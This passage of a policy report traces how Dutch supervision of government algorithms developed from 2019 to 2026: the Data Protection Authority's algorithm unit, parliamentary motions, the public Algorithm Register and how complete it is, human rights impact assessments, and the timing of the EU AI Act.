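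The AP is independent, but for the new unit's work Van Huffelen's ministry acts as the client and sets the policy goals, even though government bodies are among the main algorithm users the unit is supposed to supervise. The Minister for Legal Protection oversees the funding. Nas and Ouburg saw no conflict with the independence that European law guarantees to data protection authorities, because the unit's work extends beyond personal data. By that reasoning, the guarantee protects the unit least in its new work, which doesn't involve personal data.

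### "A supervisor that does not supervise"

The House discussed the design on 15 February 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Van Baarle welcomed the new body but called it "a supervisor that does not supervise" because, as he read the plans, it would mostly hold meetings. He wanted people who would walk into an organisation, have it open its drawers and computers, and check what it was doing.

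Other parties shared the complaint, although Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, who also had questions, was more satisfied. Evert Jan Slootweg of the CDA thought the unit looked more like a centre of expertise, and asked whether a supervisor could work at all before Parliament had set out in law what algorithms may do. Dekker had raised much the same problem in 2020. Renske Leijten of the SP wondered whether the Court of Audit would have been a more logical choice, since it actually looked inside algorithms and tested them. She said it managed six a year and that each was a huge job. She feared that in three years the House would find it had set up an entire structure and still had no supervision.

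Dekker-Abdulaziz was pleased that Van Huffelen was carrying out the coalition agreement. She asked whether the AP would be a consultative body or a working supervisor, and whether its new role would include imposing fines. She also said her party assumed that the supervisor would deal only with central government, not with companies or lower authorities. That scope was narrower than both Verhoeven's plans, which had covered municipalities and influential companies, and the design note of her party colleague Van Huffelen.

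Van Huffelen rejected the idea that the AP was powerless. She said it could investigate any algorithm that processed personal data and impose fines, and that it had already fined the Tax Administration. There was "no legal basis yet" for supervising algorithms more broadly. The supervisors would work on shared standards in the meantime, and the AI Act would almost certainly bring extra powers.

The GDPR allows the AP to ban the processing of personal data, so Leijten's objection that the AP could not take an algorithm offline was too pessimistic for systems that use such data. These include the model that scored applications for childcare benefit and almost any other system that ranks individual citizens. For these systems, the AP already had something close to the power to say "no" that Verhoeven had asked for in 2019. It had no such power over other systems. A city might, for example, use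 neighbourhood averages to decide which streets its inspectors visit, which could burden some residents far more than others even though the model contains no data on any individual resident.

Van Baarle was therefore right about the new unit. Van Huffelen kept answering questions about it with statements that were true of the AP as a whole. Even where the AP had all the powers it needed, it still had to find the faulty algorithms, and Van Huffelen could not tell Van Baarle how many high-risk algorithms the government used.

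### Leijten's motion

The argument continued in the full chamber on 28 March 2023, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. Leijten said that a system used in Rotterdam to search for welfare fraud gave high scores to single women on benefits with another nationality. In motion 988, she asked the government to organise and equip the AP to supervise the operation, use and content of algorithms.

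Van Huffelen advised the House to reject it, saying this was already happening. She said there was money for it, the new directorate would work with other supervisors, and the government would keep checking that the AP was well enough equipped. That reply is hard to reconcile with what she had told the committee six weeks earlier. If supervision beyond personal data had no legal basis, the AP could not yet supervise the content of algorithms in general, which was the gap Leijten wanted to close.

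Barbara Kathmann of the PvdA said she would support motions for a supervisor with stronger enforcement powers. Dekker-Abdulaziz did not discuss Leijten's motion. Her own two motions that evening were about access to personal data within government and research into AI safety. She also pressed Van Baarle to use the AI Act's definition of a high-risk algorithm.

Kathmann, with Van Baarle and a GroenLinks member, made a proposal closer to Verhoeven's first one. They asked the government to investigate whether teams of experts with full, confidential access to an algorithm could help fight discrimination. Verhoeven's 2018 motion had also asked for the results of such audits to be published. Van Huffelen called Kathmann's proposal a very good idea and left the decision to the House.

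She was much less willing to make rules of her own before the AI Act arrived. Van Baarle had asked for a Dutch definition of high-risk algorithms and for model contracts that would protect people from discrimination when public bodies buy a system. She advised against both, and he told her he was fed up with manuals and referrals to Brussels. She argued that organisations in the Netherlands use many algorithms from abroad, which a European law can reach more easily than a Dutch one. This is convincing for products on the open market but less so for the government's own conduct, since Nas and Ouburg had pointed out that central government can bind itself with a policy rule, without an act of Parliament.

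### The AI Act and the AP in 2026

The AI Act is largely a product safety law, under which manufacturers must show that a risky system meets certain requirements before they sell it. Nas and Ouburg noted that the AP's staff had no experience with that kind of supervision, which was familiar to the inspectorates that check medical devices and radio equipment. The AP was therefore not the obvious choice for every task under the Act, but it wanted a central role, arguing that many worries about AI concern the use of personal data.

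The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. That November the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, jointly advised the government to divide supervision among several regulators. Existing inspectorates would supervise AI in the products they already checked, the financial supervisors would cover finance, and the AP would take on most of the other high-risk uses. The AP and the RDI would coordinate. The AP would again be near the centre of a network, but this time the members would have powers under the new law. The Netherlands missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to appoint their authorities.

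The AP's coordinating directorate began reporting publicly on the risks of algorithms in July 2023, some months before the deadline in the design note. But the AP's harshest findings still come from its older role as data protection authority. In November 2026 it found that the Tax Administration had failed ten of twelve privacy checks, including those on human involvement and discriminatory selection, two of the subjects that had led Verhoeven to ask for a watchdog. A cabinet had resigned almost six years earlier over the Tax Administration's treatment of parents. The finding shows that the AP now examines such systems under its existing powers, but also that those powers had achieved little inside the Tax Administration by then.

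Funding for this work is under pressure again, because a cabinet led by D66 plans to cut the AP's total budget to 56.8 million euros in 2027. The 3.6 million set aside for the algorithm unit would be about 6% of that. If the unit keeps all of it, the savings will have to come from the rest of the AP, including the privacy enforcement that can actually stop an algorithm.

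## 2019 to 2026: from a duty to report algorithms to a public register

In May 2019, Verhoeven complained that nobody kept a central record of the government's algorithms, but in his motion he asked for supervision rather than such a record. On 10 September, in a debate on the Council of State's advice about digital government, he and Van der Molen wrote in motion 632 that the government had no clear view of which algorithms public bodies were developing and using. They asked the cabinet to include a notification duty (*meldplicht*) for far-reaching algorithms in the supervision proposal it was already working on. They did not define "far-reaching" or list what a public body would have to report.

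The House adopted the motion on 24 September. Only the VVD and the right-wing opposition party Forum for Democracy voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport van de Raad van State over de digitalisering* (2019). The ChristenUnie had opposed the June motion on supervision but supported this one, so the VVD was the only governing party to vote against it.

Frissen and colleagues raised the idea of a duty to report algorithms in their interviews that autumn. Interviewees agreed that neither the government nor its supervisors had a good overview of the algorithms in use. A duty to report them could help supervisors decide where to look, inform public debate and strengthen the House's own oversight. But many interviewees doubted that it would work, and the researchers advised against it.

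The researchers thought it would be very hard to decide which algorithms the duty to report should cover. It could be limited to systems that use personal data, or it could extend to others, such as the one that helps decide when to close the Maeslantkering, a storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. The effect of an algorithm also depends on what officials do with the result. The researchers feared that a duty to report would create false certainty, as had happened under the old Dutch privacy act. That act required organisations to report automated processing of personal data for inclusion in a register. Nobody tested whether the processing was lawful, yet organisations and citizens took an entry as a sign that the supervisor approved.

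Frissen and colleagues preferred an impact assessment before a public body started using an algorithm. If a risk remained, the body would have to consult the relevant supervisor and perhaps also publish the algorithm. Ministers accepted this advice and rejected the notification duty in the cabinet's *Reactie op het onderzoek ‘Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen’* of April 2020.

Experience with the old privacy register is a good reason to explain clearly what an entry means, but a weaker reason to have no list, because a supervisor can't investigate an algorithm it has never heard of. Prior consultation also depends on the public body noticing the risk, and the benefits agency in the invented example might not notice it.

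### Reporting to a supervisor and publishing to citizens

Verhoeven had asked for source code to be published in 2018, but motion 632 made reporting part of supervision. The government later built a public register instead. A report to a supervisor can include details that a government would keep from the public, such as the thresholds in a fraud model. The supervisor can compare reports, choose the riskiest systems and demand the files, but citizens see none of this and have to trust the supervisor to act. Anyone can read a public register and ask questions, but public bodies leave out what fraudsters could use, and nobody has to follow up.

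A public register is also more useful for studying a system than for contesting one decision. The Interior Ministry drew this distinction in its *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025), a summary of a public consultation. Information about a whole system lets journalists, researchers and interest groups check whether it consistently disadvantages some group, but a person who wants to object needs to know which data and rules led to the decision about them.

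The Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) contains an example of the second problem. A Mr de Blauw wants to object to the official value of his flat, which is higher than that of other flats of the same size in his building. The municipality's digital platform keeps redirecting him. A register entry could show him what kinds of data the valuation model uses, but he would still need someone to explain his own valuation.

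In March 2025 the House unanimously adopted a motion by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, according to the Tweede Kamer's records. They wanted public bodies to tell people in their letters when automated risk selection had led to a decision about them, and how to object.

### From Amsterdam to a national register

Amsterdam opened a public algorithm register in September 2020, at the same time as Helsinki. According to Frissen and colleagues, the city had become interested in algorithms partly because route planners were sending cars and tourists down unsuitable streets and because the arrival of Uber caused concern. As officials built up expertise, they turned their attention to the city's own systems.

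GroenLinks leader Jesse Klaver and others asked for a national register in January 2021, in the parliamentary debate on the childcare benefits scandal. Laurens Dassen of Volt, a pro-European party, later led a motion to make registration compulsory. Van Huffelen launched the register on 21 December 2022, a day before she presented her design for the AP's algorithm unit. Her ministry later dated the launch to early 2022, but the Digital Government web page *Algorithms* confirms the December date.

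Van Huffelen's launch letter, the Ministerie van BZK's *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (2022), referred to the motions by Klaver and Dassen and to the coalition agreement. Eddie van Marum, a later State Secretary, credited Klaver's motion again in 2025, but neither he nor Van Huffelen mentioned Verhoeven's. Verhoeven's motion came 16 months before Klaver's and dealt with the same lack of an overview of algorithms, but the cabinet had rejected the reporting duty he asked for. The setting of Klaver's motion suggests that the benefits scandal did more than Verhoeven's motion to revive the idea.

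Van Huffelen wrote that the standard form for describing algorithms drew on existing registers, including Amsterdam's, and on the Court of Audit's assessment framework and several impact assessment methods. Each public body remained responsible for its own descriptions and could leave out algorithms where a legal or other justified exception applied, for example in criminal investigation, defence or intelligence work.

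### What an entry contains

The health inspectorate, the IGJ, uses an algorithm to decide which new care providers need attention first. A new provider fills in a form, which goes into an inspectorate system called NiZo. A decision tree then helps to prioritise the providers, and the inspectorate follows up with requests. The summary in the Algorithm Register in spring 2026 contained these fields:

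| Field | Entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Decision tree based on business rules | The system follows set rules |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms | The inspectorate has not listed it as high-risk AI |
| Impact assessment | DPIA | The inspectorate lists a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's check for risky uses of personal data |
| Status | In use | Providers are dealing with it now |
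| Last change | 16 April 2026 | Somebody updated the entry recently |
| Publication standard | 1.0 | Which version of the standard form applies |

The founder of a small home care company can learn from this that software may have influenced the inspectorate's interest in the company, and a journalist can learn which system to ask about. But the summary does not show which answers on the form raise a provider's priority, how often the tree flags providers who turn out to be fine, or whether it flags some kinds of provider more than others. It mentions the privacy assessment but does not give its findings.

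Some secrecy is reasonable here, because a dishonest provider who knew the rules could adjust the form. That argument does not apply to error rates, since publishing how many sound providers the tree had selected would not help anyone cheat.

### How complete the register is

On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations and 1,450 algorithm descriptions, up from about 120 descriptions in mid-2023 and 675 at the start of 2025. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and Rotterdam 28, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any. Gouda had not joined.

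The number of descriptions also isn't the number of algorithms, because public bodies sometimes combine several in one entry. The total is a poor measure of risk too. In the *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, published in July 2023, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's new algorithm directorate noted that the early entries included a system for adding document numbers to decisions.

The AP welcomed the register but wanted registration to be compulsory for high-risk systems, with a deadline for the first entries. It suggested starting with basic information on the riskiest algorithms and letting public bodies classify their own systems for the time being. It also wanted a full overview of government algorithms and their risks in the first half of 2024. Such a list would give supervisors an objective starting point for approaching an organisation, which was much of the purpose of Verhoeven's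 notification duty.

The cabinet chose agreements between ministries. That same month the ministries agreed to have the register up to date in 2025 and to include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to the Health Ministry (VWS) memo *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen* (2025). The government's guide to the register puts high-risk AI, as defined in the AI Act, in category A. Category B contains other algorithms with a considerable impact, including those that select people for checks.

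In February 2025 Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC complained that the register was still very sparsely filled. In a motion that the Tweede Kamer adopted in March, he asked every ministry for a plan to register its category B algorithms. The Education Ministry told the Tweede Kamer by letter that it aimed to do so by 1 July 2026, and the Infrastructure Ministry told it that it would finish in 2026 at the latest.

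According to the Finance Ministry's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Tax Administration had no algorithms in category A and 84 in category B, so a register limited to high-risk AI would have contained nothing from it. It had dealt with 39 of the 84, which resulted in 35 published descriptions. The separate benefits office, whose risk model had been part of the childcare scandal, was not due to follow until 2026.

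The Ministerie van SZW, the Social Affairs Ministry, warned that registering algorithms required scarce IT specialists, whom organisations also needed for work such as modernising old systems. Registration appears to have slowed after the 2025 deadline. According to the dashboard, public bodies added 272 descriptions between July and December 2025, but only 144 between December and early June 2026. They may have published the easiest ones first, or had fewer left to publish.

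There is no reliable count of all government algorithms. The Court of Audit came closest in October 2024, when it counted 433 AI systems at central government organisations and found only about 5% of them in the register. In the Tweede Kamer debate of February 2025, Doğukan Ergin of DENK said that 4% of algorithms were registered. He proposed a motion asking for a plain list of systems that could affect people without meaningful human involvement, since a list would be quicker to make than full descriptions. State Secretary Zsolt Szabó advised against the motion because the government was already filling the register.

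### A commitment without a law

Van Huffelen had expected compulsory registration to start in 2024 at the earliest. On 9 September 2025, in a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, Van Marum told the House that he did not think the time was right yet for a legal duty. Ministries had therefore committed to registration as a matter of policy, but no general law required it of public bodies.

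Van Marum pointed to the growing number of entries in the register and to the Algorithm Framework (*Algoritmekader*), a government guide to the rules and tools for responsible use. He wanted to turn the framework into a set of standards that independent IT auditors could test. Administrators would then answer for the audit results to their own municipal council or other governing body, and central supervisors could build on that. He had also asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register.

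An audit could find omissions that the dashboard cannot show. But Van Marum's plan does little about a municipality that publishes nothing if its council does not ask why. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already called for compulsory registration of all algorithms used to prepare or make decisions, and one private respondent to the ministry's consultation wanted the same. A legal duty would give a supervisor a rule to enforce, though it would not solve the shortage of specialists.

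### The human rights assessment and the AI Act

In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) for the Interior Ministry. It is a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, the kind of assessment the government had preferred to a notification duty. To complete it, a team with different kinds of expertise discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, which data and method it will use, and what staff will do with the results. The team then identifies which human rights are at stake, how seriously the algorithm would affect them, whether its purpose justifies that effect, and whether a less harmful method would do. The IAMA is now part of the Algorithm Framework.

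The AP supported the IAMA but called it time-consuming and disproportionate for some algorithms. It advised organisations to identify their most important algorithms first. Organisations therefore still have to decide which algorithms are important enough, a problem that Frissen and colleagues had raised against the notification duty. An assessment also takes much more work than a short notification, so choosing the wrong algorithms wastes more effort.

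The AI Act will bring legal duties for part of this field. Public bodies will have to register their use of most kinds of high-risk AI in an EU database. They will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the market supervisor of the results. Police, migration and border control systems will be registered in a section that only the authorities can see. This is close to the notification duty of 2019, because the supervisor is informed but the public is not.

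The European duties cover fewer kinds of systems than the Dutch register. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the health inspectorate's decision tree probably falls outside it. Szabó told the House in February 2025 that the rules for high-risk systems would take effect in 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Most of the systems that public bodies use to assess people therefore come under the earlier date.
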